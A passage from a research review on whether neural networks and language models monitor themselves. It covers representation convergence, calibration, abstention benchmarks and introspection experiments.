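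In the more recent *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network is trained to discover how its own units function by intervening on them. It ranked its most critical units perfectly, but so did simpler methods, such as comparing the sizes of the weights. It had a clearer advantage at finding redundant pairs, in which either unit can cover for the other. It scored 0.54 on this task, where 1 is perfect, while adding up the effects of disabling single units scored 0.01. It mostly failed to find pairs of units that complement each other.

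### A self-representation that develops in stages

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, built up a small network one component at a time to find out when it would represent its own actions. The network has 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters, and it is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. At first it only predicts four fluctuating signals. Later, its output changes one of those signals, so it affects part of what it observes.

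The network seemed to learn to take its actions into account. When Ye disconnected the actions, its predictions recovered to 74.8% of their earlier accuracy. A control network, whose actions were random noise with matching statistics, recovered to only 57.2%.

But the network kept almost no readable record of having acted. Ye trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state, to recognise the 50 steps after a burst of action. The probe recognised only 12.3% of them, even though training had pushed the network to encode the same information. Ye calls this difference between using one's actions and representing them the "encoding gap".

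The gap narrowed when the network received an extra input, a running average of the size of its recent actions. The probe then recognised 56.5% of the steps. But this input comes close to giving the network the answer. The average shrinks by 5% per step once the actions stop, so it falls to half after about 14 steps and to about 8% after 50, just as the period the probe has to recognise ends.

Ye concludes that four conditions are jointly sufficient:

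- The network has an internal state that persists and never resets.
- Its actions affect what it observes next.
- It receives feedback about its own actions.
- It learns to predict before it learns to choose its actions.

The probe recognised 66.3% of the steps when the fourth condition was met. When the network learned both skills at once, the figure ranged from 21.5% to 60.5%, depending on how fast the network learned to act. Ye considers the fourth condition's ordering the most reliable route, but not the only one.

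Twelve alternatives failed. Stronger actions improved recognition by only 1.9 percentage points, and using a slowly fading average of the network's state never raised recognition above 34%. A more complex probe did worse than the simple one. Adding a large, fully connected layer didn't lead the network to separate itself from the world or recognise when another agent had acted. In several of the other failures, the network was learning to act but ended up with nearly constant or nearly random actions.

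Ye also tested whether a self-representation lasts without training to maintain it. Ye first trained the main network and the control network to encode whether they were acting, which they did with accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%. Ye then removed that training signal and ran both for another 5,000 steps. The main network's accuracy was still 94.9%, while the control's fell to 53.9%, near chance. Ye infers that a self-representation lasts only where it is causally useful, in this case for predicting the signal that the network's actions change.

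If that is right, it would help explain why self-monitoring might persist in some systems and disappear from others. But Ye froze all the weights during those 5,000 steps, so training can't have preserved a useful representation or removed a useless one. The control network may have needed constant small corrections to stay accurate. Most of the results also come from a single run. Prediction alone led the network to use its own actions, but the explicit representation required training and, for recent actions, a purpose-made input.

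### Confidence signals that nobody rewarded

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, gave an agent three self-monitoring modules that it was free to ignore. The agent has about 37,400 parameters and looks for food while avoiding two predators in a one-dimensional world. One module outputs a confidence level and a measure of surprise, another predicts the agent's future internal states, and the third estimates how much is happening.

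The module's own training target covered surprise but not confidence, so the confidence level could become informative only by helping the agent survive. This makes the experiment a good test of whether a confidence signal appears without being trained for directly. No such signal appeared in 20 runs. The confidence level stayed almost constant, and changing it artificially barely affected the agent's behavior. Agents with the modules ate 0.75 items of food per death, and agents without them ate 0.74.

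Xie then connected the modules directly to the agent's decisions, for example by making it explore more when confidence was low. Xie tested this version against the others in a harder world, with poisonous food, noisy observations and predators that changed their behaviour. It ate 1.08 items per death, compared with 0.90 for agents with the optional modules, 1.03 for agents with none and 1.18 for agents with no modules but a larger network. None of its differences from the others was statistically significant.

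In the simpler world, the agent could observe everything it needed, so monitoring itself was unlikely to help. The harder world hid some of that information, but self-monitoring still brought no clear benefit. Xie also tried a two-dimensional world, but the agents there barely learned to survive, so those results are weak evidence about whether self-monitoring helps.

Classifiers have a confidence signal without a separate module, because they give a probability for each possible answer. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) tests for a better signal in predictive coding networks, which settle on an answer by reducing an internal error called energy. The proposed signal was the gap between the two lowest energies, with a large gap indicating a reliable answer. The paper reports that this measure reduces to softmax, the usual calculation of the output probabilities,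 so it doesn't reveal a separate monitor inside the network.

Artificial evolution has had more success. In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) evolved networks that monitor their own memory, and found similarities to the two levels in Nelson and Narens's scheme. According to their analysis, the networks refer to the memory itself, which researchers have struggled to establish in animals. But because Yamato and colleagues set out to evolve this ability, their result shows that selection can produce it, not how often it would appear in networks evolved for something else.

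### How many independent trials are there?

None of the networks in the attention experiments learned about attention from human text, but the experiments share many of their methods. Fewer of them are independent than the number of papers suggests. Graziano co-wrote three of the papers, Piefke and colleagues reused his game, and Farrell and colleagues reused the design by Liu and colleagues.

The systems are also tiny. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has more than 200,000 times as many parameters as Xie's agent. Self-monitoring might not appear in such small networks because they lack spare capacity, or because their tasks are too simple to require it.

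Only Piefke and colleagues' agents developed something like a self-model without being trained to, and they did so in one game, with one run per noise level. Piefke and colleagues propose replacing the square with an unstructured resource that the agent can use in any way. Running that version with many random starting weights would show how often an agent learns to track its own attention when the design doesn't steer it towards doing so.

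## Do independently trained networks come to represent the world in the same way?

Researchers have tested for convergence on a much larger scale by studying how networks represent the outside world. They give the same inputs to networks that different teams trained on different data, then compare the networks' activations. If very different networks come to represent the world similarly, one might expect them to come to represent themselves similarly too.

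### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their designs, training goals and types of data differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. The shadows correspond to the data a network receives, such as photographs and sentences, and according to the hypothesis, better networks recover more of the world that produced the data.

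It makes no sense to compare two networks' activations number by number, because the 500th number in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Researchers instead compare which things each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues do this with a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

1. Collect a set of pictures with captions.
2. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
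3. For each item, list the *k* other items with the most similar activations, separately for each model.
4. Calculate what share of the two lists matches, and average this over all items.

Suppose the items are a dog, a wolf, a cat, a goldfish and a shark, and *k* is 2. The vision model might put the dog closest to the wolf and the cat, which look like it. The language model might put it closest to the cat and the goldfish, which people also keep as pets. The models share one of the dog's two nearest neighbors, the cat, so the overlap for the dog is 0.5.

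Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each one's 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) across models. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to overlap more with vision models. But the overlap only reached 0.16, or fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the similarity is real but far from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

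They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, so they are less likely to learn complicated ones that fit the data equally well. The argument about tasks closely resembles Powell and Mariscal's premise that a problem has few good solutions.

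Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each type of data records every event in its own way without losing any information. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur close together. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to two observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

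PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

Suppose rain and open umbrellas each appear 10% of the time and appear together 8% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would appear together only 1% of the time. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of the ratio of these two rates, ln 8, or about 2.1. A network trained on camera images and one trained on a complete written record would both learn this value, because the same events produced both sets of data.

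But real data loses information. Huh and colleagues point out that touch doesn't reveal colour and it's hard to imagine a picture of "I believe in the freedom of speech". The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong about convergence. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he notes that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

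### How model size inflates the scores

Many studies use a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares the two models' similarity scores for every pair of items, so it accounts for how similar items are and not just which ones are closest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on such measures even when their representations are unrelated.

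Width, the number of activations a layer produces for each item, is one reason CKA can be high even when models have learned nothing. Long lists of random numbers are nearly all unrelated to each other. If two models each produced such lists, both similarity tables would show each item as similar only to itself. The tables would look alike, so CKA would be high. This effect grows as width increases relative to the number of items.

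Depth also raises similarity scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, while models with 24 and 40 layers give 960. The highest of 960 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

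calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17, and any score below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall layout.

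### What exactly converges?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either change could explain the difference in results.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. It rose with model capability much as nearest-neighbour overlap did, and the result held after calibration.

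They then made both measures stricter, so that a shared link counted for less if its length differed between the two models. When the lengths differed by 10%, the link kept 91% of its weight under the mildest version, 39% under the next and almost none under the third. The average local score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the global score fell by almost the same proportions. A stricter measure inevitably lowers the scores, but the upward trend with capability also weakened.

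The two papers agree in three of the four cases:

| | Which items are linked | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | Convergence | Little or no convergence |
| The whole set of items | Convergence, in the one paper that tested it | Little or no convergence |

The disagreement is about the bottom left cell, and the evidence there is weaker than it looks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one.

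Shi and colleagues also question the right-hand column. They show that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend into a falling one. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as in the original study, the trend in CKA did not change direction. So it is still an open question whether networks converge on the same overall layout.

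Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why different networks could give a thing the same neighbours but at different distances. In their account, a network represents each thing roughly as a sum of its attributes, so a dog might be "animal" plus "furry" plus "pet". Different networks represent a thing with mostly the same attributes but weight them differently. Things that share many attributes therefore stay close in every network, while the exact distances vary.

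### How much do they share?

The similarity between vision and language models is also fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours that each kind of model finds. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they increased the number of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million. In a small set, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

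Comparing the ten nearest neighbours is a much finer test among 15 million items than among 1,024, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to this. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead, the overlap stayed stable. However, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets, even with ten neighbours. Vision and language models seem to represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently.

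Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered a trend with cleaner and more informative captions (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026). Language models that did better on a broad knowledge test then overlapped more with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66), but scores on maths problems had no significant relationship with overlap. Overlap between vision and language models reached about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

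Some of the convergence may come from shared architecture, in which case the networks are not fully independent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. The networks received their visual input from different pretrained vision models. Over ten rounds of training, the internal representations of networks that used transformer-based vision models generally became more alike, while those of the one network that used an older convolutional design remained different.

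Li and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture limits convergence. But the network with the convolutional vision model also did much worse on two of the three tasks scored by success rate, so its representations may have remained different because it had learned less.

### Similar representations of what?

Even perfect overlap wouldn't settle what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The intuitive reading is that the state represents dogs and the system mistook the horse for one, but the correlation fits "dog or badly lit horse" just as well, and on that reading the system made no mistake.

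Even if two networks shared exactly this state, that would not settle which of the two readings is right. Landau and Keren favour theories in which the content of a state depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. For instance, if the state makes the system throw a stick, there is more reason to say that the state represents a dog.

This objection is strongest against the claim that networks are recovering the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues could instead make the weaker claim that networks develop similar useful structures, which is enough for a question about convergence. But the objection still matters a great deal for self-monitoring, because a pattern of activations that correlates with being right could represent "I know this", "this question is easy", or nothing that the network uses.

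### Shared but unused information about correctness

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models share information about their own correctness, and whether they use it. They gave 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters 800 problems, divided equally among mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. They later added two models with about 70 billion parameters. For each problem, they recorded the model's activations at every layer and whether its answer was right.

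To look for shared information, they used a probe that adds up the activations with learned weights:

1. They trained the probe on one model's activations to predict when that model would be right.
2. They applied the same probe to a second model's activations.
3. They checked its predictions against the second model's results.
4. They repeated this for every pair of models, in both directions.

The transferred probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 55% when the labels were shuffled so that there was nothing to learn. A stricter baseline, which ignores the activations and always predicts a model's more common outcome, would be right 62.9% of the time. The probe therefore gets about three more answers right per 100 than this baseline. The advantage was small but fairly consistent, appearing in 78 of the 91 pairs.

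The probe may have detected easy problems rather than self-knowledge. Some problems are easy for nearly every model, so a probe that detected only those would transfer well. Difficulty is a public signal, like the length of the delay in Hampton's memory test for monkeys, and a signal that isn't specific to either model is more likely to transfer between them.

A better test would use only problems that one model solves and the other fails. When only the first model solves a problem, its probe can be applied to the second model's activations. If the probe still predicts success, it is probably responding to the problem. If it predicts failure, it may be detecting something about the second model's own state.

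Usama and Chang then tested whether the models use this information to choose their answers. They identified the directions in a model's activations that best predicted correctness and removed them. For example, if a model had only two activations, (3, 4), and only the first carried the information, removal would leave (0, 4). Everything else stays the same, so if the answer changes, the model was relying on what they removed.

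On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. Five problems give at most 70 answers, so a single change could account for that figure. Usama and Chang therefore repeated the test on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. On average, 5.5% of answers changed, with a range of 3% to 7% across the eight models they tested.

Usama and Chang conclude that the information about correctness is largely "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has almost no effect. That may be true of how the models choose answers, but removing a few directions could leave other copies of the information intact. They also acknowledge that they would miss information the network encodes non-linearly.

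The result is much less informative about self-monitoring, because the experiment measured only whether the model's answer changed, mostly on problems where the model had no error to catch. A model could use a correctness signal to decide whether to check its answer, hedge or decline, without using it to choose between answers. Losing the signal would then affect those decisions but leave the answer the same.

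Researchers could test for control by removing the same directions and checking whether the model's stated confidence becomes less accurate or whether it gets worse at choosing when to abstain. This would also address Landau and Keren's question about function, because it would show whether any other part of the system uses the signal as information about correctness.

Other results in the paper suggest that similarity between models is a poor guide to how they reason. The models' activations were very similar in the layers before a probe could predict correctness (a CKA of 0.875) and much less similar in later layers (0.274). Except in mathematics, models were also more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved.

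Models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Width can inflate CKA, but nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and that training pushes models apart. A raw similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

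### Each model is a different object to itself

The networks in these studies learned about much the same world. Paris is the capital of France for every model, so two models that improve at geography should agree more. But one model may know the capital of Burkina Faso while another doesn't, so two models with perfect self-knowledge could give opposite answers to "Do you know this?" and both be right.

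In Usama and Chang's main group of models, the weakest solved 24.5% of the problems and the strongest solved 70.9%. If both predicted their own results perfectly, their predictions would differ on at least 46.4% of the problems. Better self-knowledge would therefore make these two models less alike in how they represent their own chances of success, whereas the Platonic hypothesis predicts that better knowledge of the world makes models more alike in how they represent it.

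The idealised proof fails here for the same reason. It requires every network's data to come from the same events, but each network that represents itself represents a different thing.

The proposed causes of convergence are also weaker for self-knowledge. Training on more tasks constrains how a network represents itself only if those tasks depend on its own states, and many don't. The amount of data matters too. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, which they attribute to noise from scarce data. A model's pretraining text contains very little about that model, since people wrote most of it before the model existed. It contains a lot about AI models in general, but models could converge on a representation of those without tracking their own states.

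Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models may hallucinate less if they are converging on an accurate representation of reality. Such models would have fewer gaps in their knowledge, but they might be no better at noticing the gaps that remain.

Independently trained networks could still converge on a method of self-monitoring. Each could develop a similar way to estimate its own chance of being right, even if their estimates differ on most questions, just as eyes that evolved separately can have similar designs but form different images when they look at different scenes. Researchers would have to compare how each network produces its estimate and what the estimate controls, because comparing which items the networks represent as similar wouldn't reveal a shared method.

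## Do language models know when they are right and what they will do?

Nearly all language models are first trained to predict the next token, so if they share a method for estimating their own chance of being right, it most likely comes from that training. The first evidence came from multiple-choice tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to an answer letter with how often answers given that probability were right. The two matched fairly well, and more closely in larger models.

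A model's confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is a single token. Open questions are harder because the probability of an answer is split among its possible wordings. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. A low probability for one wording could mean that the model is unsure of the fact, or only that there are many ways to state it.

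### Calibration about meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer:

1. They ask the model the same question 50 times, sampling from its own unaltered probabilities.
2. They group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model.
3. The share of answers in the largest group counts as the model's confidence.
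4. They check whether the largest group's answer is right.

If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. A calibrated model would be right on about 70% of the questions it answers with that confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of this kind on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, obscure facts, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, even though they got far fewer questions right. So calibration in base models doesn't seem to depend on capability, at least within that range.

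The proposed explanation starts from the fact that next-token training rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every answer in its largest group a little less likely. This adjustment multiplies the odds of the largest group by a constant:

new odds = *e*^*τ* × old odds

*τ* can depend on how confident the model is. Going from 70% (odds of 7 to 3) to 60% (odds of 3 to 2) means multiplying the odds by about 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy for the network to learn.

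A language model writes one token at a time, which makes some of these adjustments hard. To make "Paris" answers less likely from the first token onwards, the network has to start with some prediction of how likely it is to end up saying "Paris".

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues attached a small set of extra weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained these weights to predict, immediately after a school mathematics question, the distribution of answers the model would produce. Where this was easy to learn, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

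Ordinary pretraining appears to produce this kind of self-prediction without additional training. But the self-prediction is modest, because it doesn't require a second-order representation. The confidence score also exists only because researchers drew 50 answers and counted them, and nothing in the experiment required the model to use that score.

The result also has limited scope. Image classifiers often train on a similar loss, yet some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it starts to rise, while developers of classifiers care about the number of mistakes and often keep training after the loss has begun to rise. Calibration of this sort therefore looks close to inevitable for a network that minimises this loss and stops in time, when the questions resemble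 its training data, but it can disappear if the loss or the stopping rule changes.

### What post-training changes

Post-training changes the loss, and many of the assistant models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through DPO was much worse.

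This fits the explanation, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on different text, while DPO uses a different loss that doesn't favour honest probabilities. Still, the evidence comes from one model lineage and one DPO recipe. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) recounts a similar, earlier decline in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which documents worse calibration after instruction tuning.

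Step-by-step reasoning worsens calibration even without post-training. When base models reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, they became underconfident. On the school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. A model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer beforehand, so it lacks the information it needs to adjust its confidence. Most leading models now reason at length and have had a lot of reinforcement learning, so the calibration of base models is a poor guide to how these models behave.

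A model that has lost calibration can still tend to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it is 99% confident, and 40% of the time when it is 90% confident. It is badly overconfident, but its confidence still shows which answers to check first. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) report that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are right.

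### The Delegate Game

Whether a model can act on such a signal is a separate matter. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with a version of the opt-out task used with animals. Models first took an ordinary test, which showed which questions each of them could answer. They then played the Delegate Game:

1. The model sees a record of 50 other questions that it and a simulated teammate have answered, with feedback on the teammate's answers.
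2. For each new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate.
3. The goal is to maximise the number of questions that the team gets right.

Suppose the model and its teammate would each get 60 of 100 questions right, and the teammate does equally well on the questions the model can and can't answer. If the model passes questions to the teammate at random, the team gets about 60 right. If it passes the 40 it would get wrong, the teammate gets 24 of them right and the team gets 84. The model never has to state its confidence, so it gains nothing from imitating how people talk about doubt.

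Ackerman tried this on 17 models from six companies, with no extra training. The test used 447 hard science problems and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

As with the monkeys' memory tests, a model could do well by noticing which questions look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations between whether the model got a question right on the first test and whether it chose to answer it in the game. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after removing what other variables explain. The other variables here included the question's subject, its length and, for the science problems, human ratings of its difficulty. For some models, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

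Many models still showed a positive relationship, but few showed one on all four sets of questions, and the highest value was only 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and the newest model tested came out in August 2025, so today's models may score higher.

A low score could mean that a model has a poor signal or that it uses a good one badly. To separate these, Ackerman measured uncertainty by how widely a model had spread its probability over the answer options on the first test. A model that puts 97% on one option is much less uncertain than one that puts 25% on each of four. This uncertainty predicted decisions better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. So some models did act on their own uncertainty, but it was a mediocre guide to whether they were right.

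The models also left much of it unused. Some rarely delegated even when their teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in 15 of the 16 conditions Ackerman checked, which looks more like a habit from post-training than a judgement about each question. Models also misread public cues. Several tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, though they did better than average on those. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction.

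Smith's model of animal behaviour suggests another simple explanation, that a language model passes whenever it has no strong tendency towards any one answer. Ackerman therefore ran a version of the experiment in which the language model could output only its decision to answer or pass, and models could still succeed.

Knowing when to pass rarely helped the team much. In most cases the team scored lower than its stronger player would have alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever led its team to a higher score, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science problems and 8.6 on the short-answer facts.

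### How often models guess

Recent models differ enormously in how readily they give a wrong answer when they could have abstained. AA-Omniscience is the factual test that instructs models to answer only when confident. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it in October, removing questions that were public or had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The guess rate below is the test's hallucination rate, or wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly:

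| Model | Effort setting | Guess rate | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | 17 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 28 October |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The settings have different names, but "high" was Argon's highest effort setting, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes.

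This table is not a ranking of self-knowledge, because a model's guess rate also depends on when it answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 25% chance on each of another 40. If it answers only the first 60, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong. Those 6 wrong answers are 13% of the 46 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its guess rate is 13%. If it answers everything, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong, and its guess rate is 100%. The model's self-knowledge is the same in both cases, and only its policy about when to answer differs, which developers can train directly.

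The published scores are consistent with such a difference. Opus 5.5 had a headline score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 48 and a guess rate of 50%, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Carbon got 58% right and, by the same arithmetic, about 5% wrong. Opus had more knowledge, or at least attempted more questions, and per 100 questions it gave about 7 more right answers and about 12 more wrong ones. Carbon might perform much like Opus if its developers had trained it to guess more often.

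The same trade-off appears within Google's models. Carbon's accuracy was 10 points higher than Argon's, but its guess rate was also higher, at 11% compared with 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guess rate of 50% in October, and its successor reached 59% in November, even though the successor's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2.

Smaller models with similar levels of knowledge can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions that a model should answer with questions that it should decline. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B correctly answered 41% and 44% of the questions they should have answered. But Llama declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined, while Mistral declined 94%. Qwen3-8B declined all of them, but it also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. Mistral declined under 4% of those, so its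 results are much better evidence than Qwen's that a model can tell the two kinds apart, though it might do so from how the questions look.

Some wrong answers also aren't guesses in the ordinary sense. Liu and colleagues cite Simhi and colleagues, who found that models hallucinate with high certainty across many tasks. A model that has learned a false date as firmly as a true one has no internal uncertainty to act on. The guess rate counts that error the same way as a blind guess.

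Researchers could measure self-knowledge separately by varying the penalty for a wrong answer and recording how each model's results change. They could then compare two models at the same number of attempted questions. The model that made fewer errors on equally difficult questions would be better at choosing which questions to attempt.

Very low guess rates show that current models can learn to withhold most of their wrong answers without giving up most of their right ones. Argon got about 48% of the questions right and only about 2% wrong, a ratio that a general reluctance to answer can't explain. But the large gap between companies suggests that this behaviour depends heavily on what each company rewards.

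### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model could know how likely it is to be right without knowing what it will say, much as people can be sure they know a name they can't recall. The usual test of self-prediction is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does with the same evidence.

Suppose model A correctly predicts 70% of its own choices, and model B, after training on a record of A's choices, correctly predicts 55% of them. A might just be better at predicting anything, so researchers also train A on a record of B's choices. If B predicts its own choices better than A does, a difference in general skill can't explain both results.

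In an early test, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models what they would output in response to a hypothetical prompt, and the models did badly, according to Ackerman. Binder and colleagues then got a positive result in *Looking Inward* (2024) by fine-tuning models from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 families to predict properties of their own responses. They also trained other models on the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own responses better than the other models did, but this advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks.

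This is good evidence that gradient descent can quickly produce self-prediction, but poor evidence that ordinary training does. It also doesn't show that the models have a second-order representation, since, as Singh and colleagues point out, they could have silently worked out their responses before predicting them.

Song and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a self-report as introspective only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider can always learn what a model will say by running it many times, but that takes a lot of computation. Asking a similar model takes no more than asking the model itself. If a model predicts its own answers better than a very different model does, that is only weak evidence of introspection by this standard, because a similar model might do just as well.

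In practice, the best way to test whether a model has special access to its own knowledge is to compare it with a nearly identical model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues made this comparison using 21 open models from several families, without training any of them for the task. They asked the models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next. They found no evidence that a model's answers matched its own word probabilities any better than they matched those of a model with nearly identical knowledge.

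### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as between two flats, using randomly generated weights for each feature. One set of weights might make natural light count four times as much as quiet surroundings:

value = 4 × light + 1 × quiet

If light has a weight of 4 and quiet a weight of 1, a flat that scores 3 for light and 8 for quiet is worth 20, while one that scores 5 for light and 2 for quiet is worth 22, so the model should choose the brighter one. The models were trained on such choices without being given descriptions of the weights. When Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how much each feature mattered to them, the answers were fairly accurate, and further training on such reports made them more accurate.

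Random weights are a strong control because a model can't work them out from the question or from what people generally want in a flat. But the result may show only that fine-tuning stores a fact about the model ("I care about light") along with the habit. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. A model that reads a stored fact isn't observing its decision as it happens, and if later training changed the habit but not the fact, the model's report would become false. Researchers could test for this by altering the model's parameters without further training on choices.

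### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game involves no training. A model sees a question from the earlier test, with its earlier answer hidden. The experimenter tells it, sometimes falsely, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it answered before.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score measures how much more often a model changes its answer when it should:

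score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 40/80, or 0.5. The highest score any model got was about 0.5.

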